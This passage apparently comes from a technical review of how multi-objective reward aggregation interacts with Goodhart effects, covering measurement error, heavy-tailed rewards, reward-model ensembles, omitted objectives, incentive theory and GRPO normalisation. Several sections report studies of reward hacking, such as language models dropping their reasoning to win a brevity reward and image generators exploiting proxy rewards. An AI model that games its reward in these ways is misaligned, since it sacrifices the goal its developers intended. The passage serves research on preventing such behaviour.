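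It is less clear that the exact shape of the function matters. *FACES* (2026) compared four rules on the same 1,829 answers from an emotional-support system. Of the answers that a linear rule ranked in the top quarter, 11 (2.4 per cent) had critical failures. The other three rules, the geometric mean, a Chebyshev rule and a gate, ranked no answers with critical failures in the top quarter. However, the test only ranked existing answers, so no model could learn to exploit the rules.

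*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments in which language models were trained with one reward for correctness and another for brevity. Short, correct solutions existed, but when the rewards were combined in conventional ways, the models learned to give a bare answer without solving the problem. Giving brevity a lower weight sometimes delayed this but did not reliably prevent it.

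## Errors in measuring the objectives

Floors and transforms change how a score responds to measurements of the objectives, but those measurements can be wrong. Combination rules differ in how much of a measurement error reaches the score and in which objective's errors they amplify.

### How errors pass through the rules

Suppose a chatbot's true helpfulness is 10 and its true harmlessness is 0.1, but a faulty test measures its harmlessness as 1. A second chatbot's true helpfulness is 10 and its true harmlessness is 1, but a faulty test measures its helpfulness as 20.

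| True values | Measured values | Sum | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) | (10, 1) | 10.1 → 11 | 1 → 3.2 | 0.1 → 1 |
| (10, 1) | (20, 1) | 11 → 21 | 3.2 → 4.5 | 1 → 1 |

The first error raises the sum by only 9 per cent, but it more than triples the geometric mean and multiplies the minimum by ten. The second nearly doubles the sum, raises the geometric mean by 41 per cent and leaves the minimum unchanged.

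For small errors, the percentage error in a power mean is a weighted average of the percentage errors in the objectives. The weight on the error in objective i is

wᵢxᵢᵖ / (w₁x₁ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ).

When harmlessness scores 1, the other objective scores 10 and both are weighted equally, a proportional error in harmlessness gets 9 per cent of the weight under the sum, 50 per cent under the geometric mean, 91 per cent under the harmonic mean and 100 per cent under the minimum. More concave rules therefore make the combined score less vulnerable to overstated high values and more vulnerable to overstated low ones.

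An error does harm only if it changes the choice. Suppose the first chatbot competes with one that scores (11, 0.8) and is actually better on both objectives. The sum still selects the better chatbot, by 11.8 to 11, but the error makes the geometric mean and the minimum select the worse one. If the second chatbot competes with one that scores (9, 3), the error makes only the sum select the worse chatbot, by 21 to 12.

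Which weakness matters more depends on which values are harder to measure, and very low success rates are hard to measure. Suppose harmlessness is the percentage of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses, and the true rate is 0.1 per cent. In about 10 per cent of tests with 100 requests, the chatbot will refuse at least one, giving a measured rate of 1 per cent or more. If a company tests 1,000 versions that are equally helpful and all have this true rate, about five will have a measured rate of 2 per cent or more, at least 20 times the true rate. The company will select one of those five if it chooses the version with the highest product of helpfulness and harmlessness.

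Random errors also bias the minimum against balanced options. Suppose each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An option with true values of (5, 5) has an average measured minimum of 4.4, because the lower of two noisy numbers is usually an underestimate. For (4.6, 10), the average is 4.6, because the first value is almost always lower. The lopsided option therefore scores higher on average, although its true minimum is lower.

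No power mean protects against an error that all the objectives share. If a test doubles every value, every power mean doubles. If it adds a constant to every value, the arithmetic mean and the minimum rise by that constant, and the geometric mean rises by at least as much.

### Why selection favours overestimates

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law has a larger effect when there are more candidates. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score is too high by an average of 1.5 standard deviations of the error with 10 candidates, 3.2 with 1,000 and 3.9 with 10,000.

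Averaging several measurements reduces the overestimate if their errors differ. When k measurements have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two, the error in their average has a variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With five measurements and independent errors, the standard deviation falls to 45 per cent of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 77 per cent, and more measurements cannot bring it below 71 per cent. The formula applies both to five measurements of one objective and to an average of five different objectives.

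### Heavy-tailed errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that harder selection can do harm when very large errors are common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a reward as the true value plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Their main result is that the usual drift penalty may not restrain a model whose reward has a heavy tail. Suppose a model gives answers with a reward of at least t, but only a fraction c/t of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model. These rare answers add about c to the average reward, however large t is. If the starting model gives such answers with probability q, the KL divergence is roughly

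(c/t) × log((c/t)/q).

If c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, one answer in 100,000 exploits the reward. The divergence is then about 0.00016 if q is 1/t², a heavy tail, and about 10 if q is exp(−t), a light tail. As t grows, the first figure approaches zero while the second stays near 10. With a heavy tail, a model can therefore earn an arbitrarily high average reward while remaining almost identical to the starting model, and so no better by the true goal. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

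If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues find a similar contrast when an optimiser accepts any option whose score exceeds a high threshold. They concede that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. They also note that their heavy-tailed result shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, and that training may not find them.

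Bounding the reward for each answer prevents the problem, but bounding the average reward does not, because a few enormous rewards can push the average close to its limit. The model then gains most by staying near the starting model. The order of averaging and combining matters here too.

Heavy tails also affect the rules differently. A sum has a heavy tail if any of its independent inputs does, so a single heavy-tailed measure can dominate it. The minimum has a light tail if any input does, because it cannot exceed that input. The logarithm turns a tail such as 1/t² into an exponential one, which is light by Kwa and colleagues' definition, but only if developers apply it to each answer's score before averaging.

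Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched directly for sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are somewhat reassuring about those two models, but they are weak evidence about other sources of reward, and a light-tailed reward can still contain errors that training exploits.

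### Several measurements of one objective

Developers can train several reward models on the same judgements and combine their scores. This is called an ensemble, and it needs an aggregation rule even when there is only one objective.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three rules for combining scores from several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models give one answer scores of (2, 2, 2, 2, 12) and another (3, 3, 3, 3, 3). The first answer has the higher mean, 4 to 3, because one model overrates it. The second has the higher minimum, 3 to 2, and also scores higher when half the variance is subtracted from the mean, 3 to −4.

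Coste and colleagues copied the set-up behind Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curve, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters to represent the true goal. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. In half of the experiments, the researchers mislabelled 25 per cent of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human judges. They then optimised a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, either by choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers or by reinforcement learning.

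When choosing among sampled answers, the ensembles improved the final true score over single reward models by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy labels. There was no overoptimisation with the minimum or the variance penalty, but there was with the mean when the labels were noisy, as the example with the score of 12 would suggest.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small drift penalty (strength 0.01) prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when training used their mean score, but only by about 20 per cent when it used the variance penalty. Training on the mean had evidently pushed the language model towards answers that some of the reward models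 overrated.

These results depend on the models making different mistakes. Gao and colleagues had already warned that the synthetic set-up might not carry over to practice, because real reward models may share many of their errors. Lambert lists several sources of error, including reward models that cannot represent people's preferences or that overfit their training data. Retraining with different random seeds can reveal overfitting, because the resulting models may disagree, but similar models are likely to share the same inability to represent preferences.

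Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models on human judgements. They built five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and turned each one into five reward models per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members started from the same language model with ensembles whose members started from different ones.

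All 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about the answers that optimisation favoured. Two reward models trained from different initial models gave their highest scores to different answers in a set of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles also worked better when their members came from different initial models. In a summarisation task, optimising against a single reward model produced summaries that beat the starting model's 85.3 per cent of the time on average. The figure rose to 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members shared an initial model, and to 90 per cent for one whose members had different initial models. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

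The minimum did worse than the other rules overall, though slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models. Taking the minimum also requires the reward models' scores to have a common zero point. If one model's scores for a question are all 100 points lower than the others', the minimum always comes from that model, so the ensemble is no better than a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues changed the training so that the scores for each question centred on zero.

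Even the better ensembles failed when their members shared a preference. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such cases:

- Chatbot answers in list form rose from about 8 per cent in the human data to about 50 per cent after training.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied about twice as much from the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
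- They also left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so the error could not be detected from disagreement between the models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about borderline answers similar to their training data, but can make the same mistake about answers far from it.

The two studies therefore reach different conclusions about ensembles, and the more pessimistic one is probably the better guide to practice because it used human data. However, Eisenstein and colleagues judged answers with automatic evaluators, and the amount of reward hacking they measured depended on the evaluator. They found less with an evaluator trained on the same judgements as the reward models than with a language model that had not been trained on those judgements.

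Both experiments are several model generations old. More recent work has mainly tried to reduce the computation ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions in which the members share most of their parameters, or in which developers average the parameters of several reward models into one. Both save computation, but the formula for correlated errors suggests a drawback, since members that share more are likely to make more of the same mistakes.

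### Errors in several objectives at once

An ensemble measures one objective several times, whereas *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies rewards for different objectives, each of which becomes misleading when optimised past some point. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for the true goal, the researchers averaged other measures of the text's quality and variety.

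They first trained models on each of the two rewards separately, without a drift penalty. In both cases the true score rose and then fell. They then plotted the true score against both rewards and fitted a smooth surface. The surface peaked at a different pair of reward values from those at which the true score had peaked in the separate runs. A developer who finds the best value of each reward alone, and then stops training when both rewards have reached those values, may therefore stop in the wrong place.

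Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards. This is plausible because, if longer replies raise both rewards, training on one also raises the other, and the second may pass its useful range before the first reaches the end of its own. But they studied only one pair of rewards and did not vary the correlation. They also estimated the peak from a fitted surface, and none of the training runs on single rewards reached it. The experiment is stronger evidence that the stopping points interact than that correlation explains the difference.

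Their remedy resembles a threshold rule, but each reward should reach its target and not exceed it. In one version, training keeps the model as close as possible to the starting model while bringing each reward to its target. Each reward's weight automatically rises when the reward is below its target and falls, possibly below zero, when the reward is above it. With a fixed weighted sum, more of a reward would keep raising the score after it had stopped being useful. However, setting the targets requires repeated checks against the true goal or a trusted substitute.

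More objectives can also make a reward harder to exploit. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined an ordinary reward model with one that scored separate attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They tested the combination on questions from a different source than the training data. When they used the average of the two models' scores in reinforcement learning, the true score, as judged by a larger reward model, rose steadily. Two existing methods did less well. But when they used the average to choose the best of up to 405 answers, it did worse than the ordinary reward model alone.

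Zhang and colleagues blame the weak attribute model, which had less training data. Averaging a good measure with a noisier one can be less accurate than using the good one alone. If one measure has an error variance of 1 and the other has an independent error variance of 9, their equal average has an error variance of 2.5. Giving the better measure 90 per cent of the weight would reduce this to 0.9. Zhang and colleagues instead trained both kinds of score on a shared network, so that the plentiful ordinary comparisons also improved the attribute scores. The combined model did better than the alternatives in both tests, even when the researchers used only its ordinary score.

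### Staying where the measures are reliable

If all the reward models can be wrong at once, a developer needs a warning that does not depend on disagreement between them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks whether an answer resembles the reward model's training data. The researchers train a model to predict the next token in that data, and call an answer unsupported if it contains a token that this model rules out at that point.

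They then compared answers from a model in training with the starting model's answers to the same questions. The reward model agreed with the model standing in for the true goal in 75.91 per cent of comparisons involving supported answers and 58.10 per cent of those involving unsupported answers. The second figure is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on.

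Dai and colleagues' method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during training and leaves other tokens' values unchanged. The usual drift penalty, by contrast, also discourages new answers that the reward model can judge well. Dai and colleagues report that their method prevented overoptimisation better than the alternatives, including ensembles. It can still fail if bias in the training data makes the reward model wrong about familiar answers, because the method does not penalise those answers.

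A cautious rule can also cover every reward that might be the true one, where an ensemble covers only a handful of models. Karwowski and colleagues derived such a worst-case method for rewards within a given angle of the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, develop the idea for Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy, and maximise the worst result that any such reward could give. The improvement in true reward is then at least

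r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

where g is the gain on the proxy and χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. Both the gain and the improvement are in standard deviations under the base policy.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the gain on the proxy is 1. If χ² is 2, the true improvement is at least 0.2. If the same gain requires a larger change, with a χ² of 5, the lower limit falls to −0.4, and the policy may be worse than the base policy. In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case results than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Because Liu and colleagues trained their policies for the worst case, the policies' higher average rewards over a wide range of correlations are more persuasive evidence. The guarantee requires a sound estimate of r and covers only situations that the base policy sometimes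 visits. In other situations, the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be.

### Molecular design

Drug designers face the same difficulty when they use several predictors, each trained on different data. A useful drug has to act on its target, survive in the body and reach the right cells. Testing every candidate in the laboratory would be too expensive, so designers use software that proposes molecules and predicts their properties.

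*In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes how a flawed prediction can lead molecule-generating software to produce worse molecules. When the reward includes an estimate of how well a molecule binds to a protein, the software may add long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein. This raises the estimate but leaves the molecule harder to make and less able to pass through membranes. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* adds that such flaws do limited damage when designers use a score only to rank finished candidates, but the risk grows when the software uses the same score to generate them.

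Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, looked for molecules that block EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs target. They used a weighted geometric mean to combine three predicted properties: activity against EGFR, stability in the body and ability to cross membranes. When they optimised this score without further limits, the predicted properties improved, but the molecules became very different from the predictors' training data and from known EGFR drugs. The geometric mean required all three predictions to be good, but it did not account for whether they were accurate.

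Yoshizawa and colleagues then added a gate. For each predictor, they measured a molecule's structural similarity to the nearest molecule in the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. A molecule received its geometric mean only if it reached a minimum similarity for all three predictors, and otherwise it received zero. With strict minimums, no molecule may qualify, because the predictors' reliable regions may not overlap. With loose ones, the predictions become unreliable. Their system therefore searches for suitable minimums in a cycle of three steps:

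1. Choose a minimum similarity for each predictor.
2. Design molecules under those limits.
3. Score the result by multiplying the geometric mean of the rescaled minimums by the average reward of the best 10 per cent of molecules.

The search settled on minimums of 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for membrane permeability. The resulting molecules had good predicted properties and often contained a structure typical of known EGFR drugs. When Yoshizawa and colleagues removed the approved drugs from the training data, the system still produced one of them, gefitinib. In a harder test, they removed 777 molecules that were similar across the three datasets, and the system again found known inhibitors it had not seen.

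Rediscovering a real drug is better evidence than a high prediction, because laboratories have already tested the drug. But the gate only accepts molecules that resemble the training data, which partly accounts for their resemblance to known drugs. The new molecules' properties are still only predictions. Similarity to the training data also doesn't guarantee that a prediction is reliable, since a small change in structure sometimes causes a large change in activity.

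Each additional objective also leaves fewer molecules for which every predictor is reliable. If each predictor were reliable for one molecule in ten, independently of the others, three predictors would all be reliable for one in a thousand, and thirteen for one in ten trillion. Real predictors are reliable for the same molecules more often than that, but when Yoshizawa and colleagues tried thirteen properties, the system had to accept low minimum reliability for most of them.

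## Objectives left out of the score

Unlike a badly measured objective, an unmeasured one has no influence on the score, so no aggregation rule can protect it, however accurate the other measurements are.

Suppose a system has 12 units of a resource to divide among three attributes, and its score is log x₁ + log x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts given to the first two. The score is highest when the first two get 6 units each and the third gets none. Maximising the smaller of x₁ and x₂ gives the same division, and maximising their sum also leaves nothing for the third. Diminishing returns favour an even split between the two measured attributes, but the third still gets nothing, because moving units from it to either of the others always raises the score.

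The harm from this omission depends on how far the attributes can replace one another in the true goal. If the goal is the product of all three attributes, its value falls from 64 at (4, 4, 4) to 0 at (6, 6, 0). If it is their power mean with an exponent of 0.5, the value falls from 4 to about 2.7. If it is their sum, both divisions are worth 12 and the omission does no harm.

Optimising the incomplete score may still help at first. Suppose the true goal is the product of three attributes, which start at (1, 1, 10), and the score measures only the first two. Gradually shifting resources from the third attribute to the measured ones can initially raise the product.

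| Division | Product of the two measured attributes | Product of all three |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 10) | 1 | 10 |
| (2, 2, 8) | 4 | 32 |
| (3, 3, 6) | 9 | 54 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 16 | 64 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 25 | 50 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 36 | 0 |

The true value rises, peaks and falls, as in Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curve, although every measurement here is exact.

### When an incomplete proxy does unlimited harm

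Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied the general case. Their model has four parts:

- The state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible value, or floor.
- True utility rises with every attribute.
- A resource constraint limits the attributes, and raising any of them uses up some of the resource.
- The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

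The system starts from a given state and changes it continuously, pushing the proxy towards its highest feasible value.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to increase a mentioned attribute, and so raise the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this final state is not necessarily bad, as the example with the sum shows.

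The second theorem identifies when optimising the proxy is arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Then, for any u, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The proof starts from the state in the set with the highest proxy value. Taking a little from the unmentioned attribute and spending it on a mentioned one gives a feasible state with a higher proxy value, so the proxy's maximum must lie outside the set. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, some incomplete proxy can be optimised without this guarantee of harm.

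Suppose an attribute with value x contributes 1 − exp(−x) to utility, and the three attributes can add up to at most 12. If the floor for the third attribute is 0, the system ends at (6, 6, 0), with a utility of 2.0 out of a possible 2.9. With a floor of −5, it ends at (8.5, 8.5, −5), with a utility of about −145. With a floor of −10, utility falls to about −22,000. If utility were the plain sum of the attributes, it would stay at 12 whatever the floor.

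Diminishing returns usually cause the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from devoting a little more of the resource to it. Sensitivity can fall because people value further units less or because further units require more of the resource. If utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the harm follows when every sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows and the amount of resource needed for another unit never drops below some positive number.

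When each further gain in an attribute uses more resources than the last, optimising an incomplete score can therefore reduce the true total, even if the true goal is a simple sum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designer cares about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), a total of 16, and maximises the sum of the first two. The best total is 20, at (5, 5, 5, 5), but the system ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), a total of 14.1. The loss is limited here because, under this formula, pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them.

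### Holding the rest constant, or updating the proxy

One remedy is to make the system leave every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy is correct for those values, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. A system that starts from (1, 3, 8) and must not change the third attribute raises the product from 24 to 32 by reaching (2, 2, 8), but this is only half of the possible 64. It is also hard to make a system preserve many attributes that nobody has specified.

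The other remedy is for a person to update the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. This guarantees nothing by itself, since the system might greatly reduce an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain before the first update. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only to increase included ones. If the proxy always includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small enough steps then increase true utility. Progress can stall when too many attributes tie. Suppose 12 units are divided among four attributes as (2, 2, 2, 6), true utility is the product of all four, and the proxy can include only two. The three attributes at 2 tie for the highest sensitivity, so the proxy cannot include them all and the guarantee no longer applies, although (3, 3, 3, 3) would raise the product from 48 to 81.

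Combining the two remedies leads to the best state. In each round, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else constant. Starting from (1, 3, 8), the first round gives (4.5, 3, 4.5) and the second gives (3.75, 3.75, 4.5). The products of these values are about 61 and 63.

Updating the proxy requires someone to compare the sensitivities of all the attributes, including those outside the current score. This is plausible when designers leave an attribute out because it takes a lot of work to specify, but not when nobody has realised that the attribute matters.

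### Why weaker incentives can be best

Economists met the same problem when they studied pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces it with the example of a school that pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and written expression, which the tests don't cover. Similarly, a factory that pays workers by the piece may get more pieces but of lower quality, or worn-out machines.

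In their model, a worker divides effort among tasks and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. Suppose there is one measured task and one unmeasured task, and the worker does some of both. If measurement is exact or the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is

v₁ − k × v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each extra unit on the measured one. With v₁ = 10, v₂ = 8 and k = 0.5, the best rate is 6. If v₂ is 24, it is −2, so the employer would do best to penalise measured performance, even though more of it is valuable. If the tasks help each other, k is negative and the best rate is above v₁. Noisy measurement and risk aversion bring the rate closer to zero.

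Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is sometimes zero. In their example, a building contractor's work is worthless unless he takes some care, which is not measured, and time spent on one task is as tiring as time spent on another. Any bonus for finishing on time then draws all his effort away from care. On a fixed wage, he still does a certain amount of work willingly and has no reason to favour one task, so he can follow the customer's wishes.

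The 12-unit example shows the trade-off. A worker on a fixed wage might work only 6 hours, split (2, 2, 2), while the same worker with a bonus on the first two tasks might work 20 hours, split (10, 10, 0). The fixed wage gives the better result if the true goal is the product of the three numbers (8 against 0), but the bonus does if the goal is their sum (20 against 6).

Holmstrom and Milgrom find some support in the fast-food industry. Owners of franchised restaurants kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of company-owned ones usually had no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees also own the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, so they have a reason not to sacrifice it for this month's sales. An employer can also restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the neglected task, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

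Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI. They assume that a system's behaviour follows the evaluation with weight λ and the true goal with weight 1 − λ. For example, three qualities might be equally valuable, with each worth the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation might reward only two of them, at their true worth. With λ = 0.5, the system then divides 12 units of effort as about (5.3, 5.3, 1.3). With λ = 0.9, the third quality gets only 0.06 units. Wang and Huang prove that an unmeasured quality gets less than its best share whenever λ is above zero.

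Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as systems get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 5 tools create at least 15 qualities to check and 20 tools create at least 210. Developers who can run only three checks per tool would cover all 15 qualities with 5 tools, but only 60 of the 210 with 20 tools. One objection is that a single test of the final result could cover all the interactions. Wang and Huang reply that a single number gives the system only one dimension of feedback. This reply is unconvincing because the true goal in their own model is also a single number. The score's adequacy depends on whether it responds correctly to each quality.

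Effort on a measured quality can also improve an unmeasured one, as Wang and Huang acknowledge. Suppose each unit of effort on the first attribute in the 12-unit example also adds half a unit to the third. Putting 6 units into each measured attribute then gives (6, 6, 3), with a product of 108 out of a possible 128. Leaving the third attribute out of the score therefore loses about 16 per cent of the value, rather than all of it as it would without this side effect.

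### Adding measured objectives

A score with only one objective can also leave out something that matters. Optimising the first attribute alone would give (12, 0, 0), which is no better than (6, 6, 0) under any of the true goals considered so far. Whether each additional objective helps again depends on the true goal. The table splits 12 units evenly among the attributes that the score includes, out of four that are equally important.

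| Attributes in the score | True goal: arithmetic mean | True goal: power mean, exponent 0.5 | True goal: geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Under the geometric mean, adding objectives achieves nothing until the list is complete. With an exponent of 0.5, each addition helps equally.

Experiments with image generators fall between these extremes. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps. One reward, GenEval, checks whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, such as the right number of objects. Models trained on GenEval alone often drew the right objects but simplified the composition and left out the background. When the researchers added a reward that predicts human preferences,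 the models kept the objects and produced richer scenes. Reward hacking became milder and started later, but it could still take over with enough training, so the researchers recommend stopping early. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that early stopping halts training before the images collapse but does not remove the cause.

Liang and colleagues also tried a drift penalty. It slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards.

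The evidence that a second reward helps consists of example images, not a measurement of hacking. Joint training may have helped partly because it optimised each reward less. In a separate comparison with three rewards and the same number of training rounds, the newer of the two models scored 0.924 on GenEval, against 0.976 when trained on GenEval alone. The human-preference score was also lower, at 0.313 against 0.364. Comparing images at equal GenEval scores would show how much the additional reward contributes beyond slowing optimisation.

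In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) give a clearer reason why a second reward may not be enough. They trained Janus-Pro, an image generator that doesn't use diffusion. A human-preference reward led to garish colours, and an object-detector reward led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining the two gave more moderate results, but distorted rackets, duplicated limbs and similar defects appeared under every combination.

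Neither reward penalised such defects reliably. In a test on 202 pairs of images, each with one sound and one defective image, the preference reward scored the defective image higher in 94 pairs, and the detector gave both images the same score in 143. Hong and colleagues therefore built a third reward by asking a vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic defects. This reward scored the sound image higher in 161 pairs. GPT-4o then rated images from the trained generators on a scale from 0 to 1.

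| Rewards used in training | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Preference | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Preference and detector | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Preference and defects | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| All three | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The choice of objective mattered more than the number of objectives. With the preference reward already in place, adding the detector raised realism by 0.03, while adding the defect reward raised it by 0.12 but lowered the aesthetic score. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower score to less exaggerated colour. In a larger version of Janus-Pro, training on the preference reward alone reduced realism from 0.55 to 0.47, and training on all three rewards raised it to 0.65. Hong and colleagues could build the defect reward only because they had looked at the images and noticed what was wrong.

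### Caps on the measured objectives

A designer who cannot name the missing objective can still limit how much it is sacrificed by capping the measured ones, so that the score stops rising once each reaches a set level. In the 12-unit example, if both measured attributes are capped at 4, raising them past 4 at the expense of the third doesn't increase the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two theorems don't apply to a capped score, because they assume that increasing a measured attribute always increases the score.

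However, the capped score is the same for (4, 4, 4), for (6, 6, 0), and for (4, 4, 0) with four units wasted. The cap removes the reason to strip the third attribute but gives no reason to preserve it. The outcome depends on where the system starts and how it breaks ties. A system that starts at (1, 1, 10), takes only the units it needs from the third attribute, and stops when the score stops rising will end at (4, 4, 4). A small penalty for changing the starting state would encourage this behaviour.

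Caps also require a good guess about the right level. Under the same assumptions, a cap of 2 leaves the system at (2, 2, 8), with a product of 32, and a cap of 5 takes it to (5, 5, 2), with a product of 50. A cap of 6 has no effect. The right level also depends on the resources available. With 30 units, caps of 4 give at best (4, 4, 22), a product of 352, while an even split gives 1,000. If the true goal is the sum, the third attribute needs no protection, and with 12 units, caps of 4 reduce the total from 12 to 8 if the system leaves the last four units unused.

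## When the easier objective crowds out the harder one

Even when the score includes an objective and every measurement is accurate, training may improve an easier objective instead. Most of the evidence comes from language models trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and part of the problem comes from how GRPO uses rewards.

### How GRPO uses several rewards

For each prompt, GRPO works in four steps:

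1. The model writes a group of answers, typically eight.
2. Each answer receives a reward. If there are several rewards, developers usually add them.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

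Suppose four answers have total rewards of 3, 1, 1 and 1. The average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the best answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Doubling every reward or adding 10 to each does not change the advantages. If all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

When developers add several rewards together, the one that varies most within the group has the most influence. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that for uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Dividing by the group's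 standard deviation does not correct this, because it scales both rewards' contributions by the same factor.

One reward may vary more than another because of its units, or because the model can already earn it some of the time. If half of a model's answers are short and 2 per cent are correct, a reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 for brevity and 0.14 for correctness. Correctness then has little influence on the combined score when correctness most needs improvement.

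### Normalising each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so the advantage becomes

(r₁ − mean₁)/SD₁ + … + (rₙ − meanₙ)/SDₙ,

where SD is the standard deviation. With two uncorrelated rewards, each now has a correlation of about 0.71 with the advantage. Changing a reward's units or zero point makes no difference.

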